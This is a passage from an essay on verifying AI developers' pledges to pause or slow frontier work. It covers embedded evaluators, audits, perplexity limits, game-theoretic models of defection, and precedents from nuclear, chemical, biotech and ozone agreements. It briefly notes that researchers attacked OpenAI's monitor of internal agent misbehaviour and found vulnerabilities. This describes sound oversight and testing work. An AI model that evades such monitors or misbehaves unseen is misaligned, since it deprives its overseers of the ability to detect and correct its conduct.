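Computing power is easier to observe, because large data centres show up in satellite images and use a lot of electricity. But observers can't tell from a data centre's size what its processors are doing. Alaga and Schuett pass on the advice that developers should plan other projects to use the computing capacity that a pause frees up, so a developer could run a data centre at full power and still be pausing honestly. A limit on computing power would also miss the gains developers keep making by using the same hardware more efficiently. In a personal comment quoted by thezvi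 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

Internal work is the hardest to see. *Research acceleration the view inside OpenAI* quotes a warning that, by default, only a few laboratories will see AI systems speeding up AI research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a much more capable model could not help build its successors, except through safety work. Outsiders would not see when the period began or what engineers asked the model to do. Even insiders might struggle to tell whether a given experiment was safety work.

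B's employees are the most likely to know that it stopped after two weeks. Alaga and Schuett suggest a whistleblower programme, through which staff could report a skipped evaluation to a regulator, an ethics board or an internal audit team. Such a programme would work better for a skipped test than for a badly run one. Few employees may know how thorough a test was meant to be, and those who do are often the ones who decided to shorten it.

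### Evaluators and audits

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. He compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. An evaluator at B could learn within days that the tests had stopped early.

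An audit usually starts later, from what the company has written down. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered February to July. It came out on 14 August, and METR published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November. If B had cut its tests short in February and described them in a similar report, an outside reviewer's verdict could have come nine months later. Readers of such reviews also cannot check much of the evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's earlier report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal evaluations and a survey of how staff used the models.

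Faster access does not guarantee that evaluators will look in the right place. METR has only six people inside Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit such a company, since keeping up with its internal documents would take most of their time. He is right about coverage, but a small team, like bank supervisors who do not read every loan file, can still deter violations if the company cannot predict what it will examine.

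Giving evaluators physical access to a company is easier than securing their independence. An evaluator that needs the company's money or goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). The right to publish is equally important. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Readers can then at least learn that something is missing, although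 they still can't judge how much it matters.

Evaluators also depend on the company's own monitoring systems, which can fail. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Attackers target evaluators too. Earlier in 2026, they stole one of METR's access keys and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that held several rivals' secrets would be an even more attractive target.

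There is still a strong case for having one organisation assess developers across the industry, because a developer deciding whether to keep restraining itself needs to know how its rivals compare. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a single team assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave the team access to its most capable internal models. The pilot covered only one month, and participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have stayed out. Alaga and Schuett describe a stronger version, in which one auditor tests every participant's models and has a contractual right to alert the others when a model fails. Developers might accept this more readily than inspection by competitors, which had little support in an expert survey that Alaga and Schuett cite.

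### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements and not cross them until their ability to monitor AI reached a set milestone. In principle, a shared number would let outsiders compare developers without reading their internal documents.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and its models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about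 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47% as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total score of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their averages are 0.8 and 1.0, and the second model wrongly looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing the total by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. Developers would still need to agree on a test text. Pachocki himself lists this problem among the measure's weaknesses, as Mint's *Explained* reports, but thinks that developers committed to transparency could find ways to compare.

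Microsoft has shown that models from different companies can be compared in a favourable case. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokens, and Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the text a special case.

That text is a snapshot of OpenAI's company code, kept out of training. To check a published score, an outsider needs the model, the text, and evidence that the model never trained on the text. If OpenAI published the code, later models could train on it and the test would lose its value. An embedded evaluator could run the test on a secret text, so a shared measure is more useful alongside evaluators than in place of them.

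A more basic objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not later training, such as the kind that teaches models to reason step by step. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

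A limit would also reverse the usual incentive, since a developer would want its score to look bad. It could train on less code, which would worsen its score on a test made of code but leave its other abilities largely intact. Or it could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its effort into later stages. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that his proposal also does not specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it.

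The measure is more convincing as a warning. thezvi argues that developers should publish their scores even if nobody can compare them across companies, because changes from one model to the next are informative. Rivals could infer from a sudden drop that a developer had sped up, provided it published the score promptly.

### Deciding what counts as a breach

Evidence that B stopped testing after two weeks does not settle whether it defected. B might say that the model had passed every test, or that better tools had made six weeks unnecessary. OpenAI concedes that interpreting shared standards will inevitably require some judgement. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as a model failing and which rival models are similar enough that they should be paused too.

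Detailed rules help, but a company can follow their wording and miss their purpose. In a response to Amodei's second essay, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. At best, readers would notice that the company had not taken the exercise seriously. Developers would therefore need to agree in advance on who will judge such cases, since each has an interest in finding its rivals guilty and itself innocent.

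### Slow discovery and repeated play

Suppose A and B share the costs of delay equally, so that joint restraint gives each 4.5, but the gain from defecting alone has risen from 3 to 6. In a single round, no side payment could make restraint stable, because each developer would need at least 6, or 12 in total, and joint restraint is worth only 9. But they may hold back if they face the same choice with every new model.

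Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with this one. At a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. If discovery takes k periods and ends cooperation for good, a defector gets 6 in each of those periods and 0 afterwards. Restraint is at least as good if

4.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 0.25. The middle column of the table gives the lowest δ that satisfies this.

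| Periods before discovery | δ needed for restraint | δ needed by B if A keeps paying it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The last column shows a danger specific to side payments. Equal shares require A to pay B 3.5 each period. If A keeps paying because it has not noticed B's defection, B gets 9.5 a period instead of 6. A should therefore withhold each payment until someone has checked that B kept its promise.

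These requirements seem easy to meet when the periods are short. If a violation stays hidden for eleven months, as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers did, the monthly δ must be at least 0.88. A company that discounts next year's profits by 10% gives next month's profits a weight of more than 0.99, so ordinary impatience would not make it defect.

A belief that the race will have one final winner could lead a developer to defect. If it thinks there is a 10% chance in any given month that someone will win for good, its discount factor δ falls from 0.99 to about 0.89, which is barely enough to sustain cooperation. At 15%, δ falls to 0.84 and the developer defects. Future cooperation is worth less to a company that doubts its rivals will still be around. Defection might also make that company the winner, in which case nobody could punish it. Pachocki expects that AI could drive fundamental advances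 in training methods as soon as 2027, and a rival who read this as a sign that the race was nearly over would have less reason to keep cooperating.

OpenAI has said that it prefers an ecosystem in which many companies can succeed to a race with one winner. If rivals believed this, they would put more weight on the future. But a company that expected to win would also have reason to say this, so rivals would probably be more reassured by evidence that trailing companies can still catch up.

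Permanently ending cooperation is a clumsy threat. Both developers would lose 4.5 a period by carrying it out, so they would be tempted to resume cooperating. A single false accusation would also end cooperation for good. If checks wrongly accused one of the developers in 5% of periods, cooperation would last 20 periods on average. A shorter punishment can be enough. With a δ of 0.9 and discovery after four periods, a defector would lose more from two periods of mutual defection than it had gained.

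Even two such periods would bring back the accident that restraint was supposed to prevent. B's rivals would do better to keep their own precautions and punish B in other ways, such as claiming damages under a contract or excluding it from shared safety research.

### Who pays to punish

Somebody has to pay to impose those penalties. If suing B costs a rival 1, every developer that benefits from restraint would prefer that another one sue. Players in public goods experiments often punished free riders anyway, but a company's directors may be less willing to spend money on what benefits the whole industry.

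The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Each of his 20 players had a level of boldness, which determined how readily it defected, and a level of vengefulness, which was the chance that it would punish a defection it saw. A player who defected gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. When a player punished a defector, the punisher lost 2 points and the defector lost 9. More successful strategies became more common over time. Players who left punishment to others did better, so vengefulness tended to die out, and boldness then spread.

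Axelrod next let players punish anyone they saw ignoring a defection. He called this rule a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Defection became rare in all five of his runs. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo re-examined the model in 2005 and found that running it longer, or slightly changing some of its parameters, could produce the opposite result. So a metanorm may help establish restraint but be unable to preserve it.

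Among AI developers, a metanorm might require companies to stop sharing safety research with a known defector, and to exclude any company that kept sharing with it. This would spread the burden of punishment among companies, but it would also punish those that honestly doubted the accusation or could not risk offending the defector because they rented its computing power. The feuds in Nikiforakis and colleagues' experiment are a reason to require an independent finding of defection before any punishment.

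The economist Elinor Ostrom found a less burdensome solution in long-lasting communities that manage their own fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that successful communities tended to share. These communities had clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, and a say for the people the rules affected. Monitors were users themselves or answered to them, penalties rose with the seriousness and frequency of violations, and members could settle disputes at low cost. Governments let the communities organise themselves, and large systems were made up of smaller ones.

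Monitoring often took these communities little extra effort because people did it in the course of other work. Where farmers took turns using irrigation water, the next in line had a reason to arrive early and make sure the previous one stopped on time. In some Japanese villages, the men who patrolled the common land could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. AI developers have no equivalent way to watch each other, because the conduct that matters most is internal.

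Developers could instead share the expense of outside evaluations. Donors currently bear part of it, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With a levy on all developers, perhaps in proportion to revenue, none would have to volunteer. An evaluator paid from this common fund would also depend less on the company it was examining. The developers would still have to stop the largest contributors from controlling the fund.

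Rising penalties would suit AI too. B might have to disclose and complete the missing tests after a first violation, pay damages after a second, and lose access to shared research if it continued. This would give an honest developer a chance to correct a mistake, but it would be far too lenient if a first violation could cause a catastrophe. Clear boundaries are harder to set, because a new company can start developing AI without having agreed to any rules.

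### How defection spreads

A violation can do most of its damage by encouraging others to do the same. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how this happens in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which models a crowd where each person joins a riot once a certain number of others, called that person's threshold, have joined.

Suppose ten developers are observing a pause, and their thresholds for defecting are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The developer with a threshold of 0 defects whatever the others do. Its defection sets off the developer with a threshold of 1, those two set off the developer with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all ten have defected. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first developer would still defect, but the other nine would keep to the pause because none of them would follow a single defector.

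The average threshold in the two groups is almost the same, 4.5 and 4.6, so a survey of how committed developers were to restraint would hardly distinguish them. An observer might wrongly conclude from the outcomes that the second group cared much more about safety. The spread of defection depends on whether another developer is ready to follow at each step. Helping the developer closest to defecting could therefore protect the whole agreement, although it may be hard to know which developer that is.

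Thresholds depend partly on how much a developer loses by restraining itself alone. A developer like B, which loses a lot, will probably follow others into defecting sooner than one like A. Thresholds also depend on how restraint prevents harm. If the accident happens unless every developer delays, one defection makes the others' restraint pointless, and all nine may give up at once.

Developers react to the defections they believe have happened, so a false report that a rival has broken the pause can set off the same chain of further defections as a real violation. Better detection has a drawback, because a violation that stays secret may not prompt any others, whereas exposing it warns other developers that not everyone is holding back. A prompt penalty can offset this by showing that defection brings no advantage.

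The process can also run backwards. Suppose that all ten developers in the first group have defected and the one with a threshold of 0 then returns to the pause under pressure. Each remaining defector now sees only eight others, too few for the developer with a threshold of 9, so it returns as well, followed by the one with a threshold of 8, and so on until everyone is back. But if the highest threshold had been 8 instead of 9, eight others would have been enough for all nine remaining defectors to continue.

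## Past cases among firms and scientists

Nuclear utilities, chemical companies and molecular biologists in the United States have each tried to police themselves, partly because one member's mistake could harm the whole group. The utilities' arrangement has lasted since 1979 and has a good reputation. The chemical companies' programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. The biologists postponed some experiments for seven months, and government funding rules later replaced their informal agreement.

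### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict regulation, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a model for oil companies. When that commission reported in 2011, INPO covered 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites.

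Each utility pays for the work on its own plants and contributes to INPO's budget according to how many reactors it owns. In 2010 the budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. This rule is easy to apply, and companies that create more risk and earn more revenue pay more, since each extra reactor usually adds to both. The utilities could also bear these costs more easily than most companies. For much of INPO's history, state regulators set electricity prices to cover approved costs, so customers paid for a good deal of the safety work.

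Every two years INPO sends a team of about 20 people to inspect each site. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the plant, where they also watch operators in simulator exercises. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes. Utilities benefit from lending staff because the visiting inspectors bring back useful ideas.

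Once a year INPO's president gathers the 26 chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). About 40% of sites get a 1. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5, which INPO last gave in the late 1980s, leads to a shutdown. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about some of its coal-fired units.

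Low grades bring a financial penalty as well as embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges highly rated sites less. It also requires each utility to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to leave INPO. Because the members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's losses, each has a financial reason to want the others' plants run well.

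GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over utilities. But INPO reports serious problems at particular plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which does have that authority. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. GAO found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of making its own inspections, so the industry's checks added to the government's.

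Even with this backing, INPO could be slow to get results. From December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's leaders lost their posts only in 1988, after the plant had shut down and INPO had pressed for their removal. An AI developer could train and release several models in that time.

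Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), nevertheless describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. His title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. In 2010 INPO's president, Jim Ellis, compared reactors' performance with that of the 1980s, in figures reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in a year and shut down automatically about seven times. By 2010 it produced about 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

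These are INPO's own figures, and there was no group of American reactors outside INPO for comparison. Stricter regulation and longer experience probably account for some of the improvement. A reactor running at 91% of capacity also sells 44% more electricity than it would at 63%, so utilities had commercial reasons to make many of the same changes. The record is better evidence that INPO helped utilities run their plants well than that it persuaded them to make sacrifices.

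The arrangement sometimes failed when safety and profit conflicted. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which INPO had been inspecting like every other plant, found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. According to Lochbaum (2017), managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. If the remaining metal had broken, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island.

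The public could not see Davis-Besse's grades, because INPO shows its assessments only to the utilities concerned, the chief executives of other utilities, the insurer and sometimes the NRC. Confidentiality probably makes plant managers more candid, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the NRC is acting on what INPO finds. In 1993 a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader obtained what it said were confidential INPO findings, and accused the NRC of going easy on the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports the NRC's reply that INPO's lists of problems were longer because INPO also examined matters unrelated to safety, but readers had no way to judge who was right.

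### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public also blamed other chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries, such as chemicals, that the public sees as unsafe or unable to control themselves. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required all its members to take part.

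Each company bore its own costs and moved at its own pace. The programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but King and Lenox point out that it could do this by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

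King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the federal government's register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any time after 1990, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. They counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than this, which let them compare how quickly members and non-members improved.

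Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they were dirtier, larger or better known. After 1990, members' relative performance improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. This difference was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They concluded that the programme had probably not made its members improve faster than other firms, but were cautious about saying that it had slowed them down.

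The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. It may also have let dirty companies deflect complaints by pointing to their membership.

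The comparison could still be unfair to the programme. If firms joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, they would have improved slowly anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from firms' reasons for joining. They give the example of a company like Dow, which might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there also changes, membership is a more likely cause. They therefore predicted membership using facts about a firm's other plants and whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme began.

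Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average, and several versions of its analysis found increases of 7–9% in toxic air pollution per employee. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither the draft nor the final results show that the programme reduced pollution. The method also assumes that a company does not transfer cleaner technology between its plants, which some companies surely do.

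The same two economists found better results for accidents over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones owned by non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66 a year for every 100 plants. Even the lower estimate would be worth about $180 million a year. A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours. If so, the programme worked best where members already had reasons to be careful.

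In 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 every member also had to be certified by an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other firms at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

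This result suggests that outside audits may not be enough to make voluntary AI commitments work. The auditors certified that a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one without polluting less. Similarly, confirming that an AI developer has a testing procedure would not establish that its models are safe.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974, before anything had gone wrong, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from tumour viruses, might escape and spread. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and so had a lot to lose from the delay.

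The rule required all researchers to hold off on these experiments until an international meeting had discussed them. Those who studied animal viruses had to delay work that was central to their careers, and nobody compensated them for it, while many who studied bacteria could continue much as before.

Nobody inspected laboratories or punished violations either, yet no scientist is known to have broken the pause. One reason is that scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them, which would have exposed any violation. The pause was also short and stopped rivals at the same point, so nobody fell behind a competitor by complying. The scientists who asked for it were among the most respected in the field, and younger researchers needed their good opinion. Many also feared that Congress would restrain them if they did not restrain themselves.

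In February 1975 around 150 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to replace it with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, such as more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. They kept a few experiments off limits. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, now thought the restrictions unnecessary. Others objected to particular rules, but lawyers warned them that they could be liable if someone fell ill.

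Most of the participants were molecular biologists. Laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had almost no say, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the planned research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel decided the work could go ahead with extra safeguards, which suggests that the scientists could have consulted the public earlier without preventing the agreement.

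The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded in June 1976. Universities set up committees to oversee the work, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other teams to copy the gene for insulin, broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost research funding and had to resign as head of his division.

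The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, and Boyer had co-founded one, Genentech, in 1976. The NIH began to relax them at the end of the 1970s, after further research had made the dangers look smaller. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with doing much to stop research from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of its risks. That is a fair description of the process, but it is harder to say how much harm the pause prevented, because the feared outbreaks may never have been likely.

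### Comparing the cases with AI

The three groups differed most in how directly their members competed and in who stood behind the rules.

| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | DNA researchers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Number of members | 26 | 130 to 160 | A small field | A few leaders |
| Competition for customers | Little | Strong | Almost none in 1974 | Strong |
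| Outside enforcement | Regulator and insurer | General environmental law | Research funder from 1976 | Limited |

A shared reputation gave each group a reason to act, but it can't explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care, since the public judged each industry as a whole. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of pollution, without reducing it. A reactor meltdown would be much harder to explain away. Some AI failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are also hard to hide, but slower harms are easier to hide. AI developers' reputations are also only partly shared. Anthropic recruits staff by presenting itself as unusually responsible, so a rival's accident might help it.

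Informal pressure works best among people who know one another, so the number of members matters. The heads of 26 utilities can meet in one room, where each can see who is letting the others down. The National Commission cites research suggesting that chemical company executives also pressed laggards at industry meetings, but over a hundred firms set their own targets, so laggards could probably avoid notice more easily. The leading AI developers are also few enough to meet in one room. But new AI companies can stay outside any agreement, whereas an American utility cannot start a reactor without a licence.

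AI differs most from nuclear power in its commercial rivalry. Utilities mostly served separate areas, so one that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to another member of INPO. This also meant they could lend each other inspectors and share their methods. INPO now lets them compare their plants' performance with the rest of the industry's, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. An AI developer that pauses can lose customers within weeks, and engineers borrowed from a rival would learn information that would be very valuable to its competitors. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raises a similar worry about copying INPO in the oil industry. Independent evaluators would suit AI developers better than inspectors borrowed from rivals.

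Like the DNA researchers, AI developers have raised the alarm about their own work, often before serious harm occurred. But an AI developer can profit from a model it keeps to itself, whereas a biologist in 1974 could gain little from a forbidden experiment without publishing it. The biologists also paused before they had companies to run. By the time of the insulin race, they could earn money as well as scientific credit, and at least one laboratory had broken a safety rule.

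Outside enforcement probably matters even when an industry has its own good procedures. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. The National Commission attributes the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. American regulators had relied heavily on standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that the standards were increasingly ones that almost every company could easily meet. INPO is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power, but an AI standards body that lobbied for its members would have the same conflict of interest as the petroleum institute.

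INPO's position is stronger still because it follows Ostrom's principle of rising penalties more closely than Responsible Care did. A utility first has to explain itself, then may pay higher premiums, and could eventually lose its insurance or its licence. The insurance could be worth copying in AI, because charging defectors a higher premium would deter B as a fine would, provided the insurer's inspectors could tell whether B had defected.

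But Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited mainly covers a utility's own losses, such as damage to its plant and the cost of interrupted power. Much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. A developer has little reason to insure against harm it will never have to pay for, so higher premiums would restrain it only if the law made it liable.

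## Past cases among governments

American utilities listened to INPO partly because a federal regulator could close their reactors. Governments have no regulator above them, and most treaties let a member leave by giving notice. They have still signed agreements that placed far heavier burdens on some members than on others. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, richer countries paid poorer ones to comply, and members threatened to cut off trade with any country that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate exempted poorer countries from emissions cuts, and the United States refused to ratify it. NATO asked every member to spend the same share of national income on defense, and most fell short for years. The Washington Naval Treaty limited Japan to a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and Japan accepted this for over a decade before withdrawing.

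### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The original text, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each country to freeze its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998.

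Rich countries had used most of the CFCs, but poorer countries expected to need many more refrigerators and would lose a cheap way to make them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol therefore let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year meet each limit ten years late, as long as it stayed below that level. The protocol made only general promises of help, and China and India stayed out at first.

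In 1990 the members added a Multilateral Fund. The amended text in *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. If a refrigerator factory changes its coolant, the fund can pay for the conversion but not for the factory. A committee drawn equally from donor and recipient countries approves the spending, which makes it harder for a government to exaggerate its costs, as B might. Under the amended treaty, a developing country that cannot comply because the money has not come can notify the other members, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do.

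The Multilateral Fund had $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and $510 million for the next three years. Later three-year budgets stayed between $450 million and $573 million until the 2024 to 2026 budget rose to $965 million. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.1 billion in total and the fund had paid out $3.9 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Rich countries contribute on the scale the United Nations uses for its own dues (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). That scale depends mainly on national income, so donors divide the bill roughly by ability to pay.

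In the two-developer example, A would defect if it had to be this generous, because covering B's whole cost of 9 would lower A's payoff from joint restraint from 8 to −1. Protecting the ozone layer offered far larger gains to share. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2011) reports estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency made in the 1980s. Complying would cost the United States $21 billion. It would gain $1,373 billion if it acted alone and $3,575 billion if the rest of the world joined, mostly by avoiding skin cancer. Other countries' participation was therefore worth about $2,200 billion to the United States, over 400 times what all donors have since pledged to the fund. The agency counted benefits up to 2165 and favoured strict controls, so its figures may be much too high, but even a small fraction of the estimated benefit would far exceed the payments.

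The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying their products that contained the chemicals. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it met the treaty's limits. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the bans, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because the bans would also help the countries imposing them, by stopping CFC production from moving abroad to escape the limits. India had been planning to make and use more CFCs, but it joined in 1992, when it was losing potential customers among the members and could expect payments for phasing the chemicals out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

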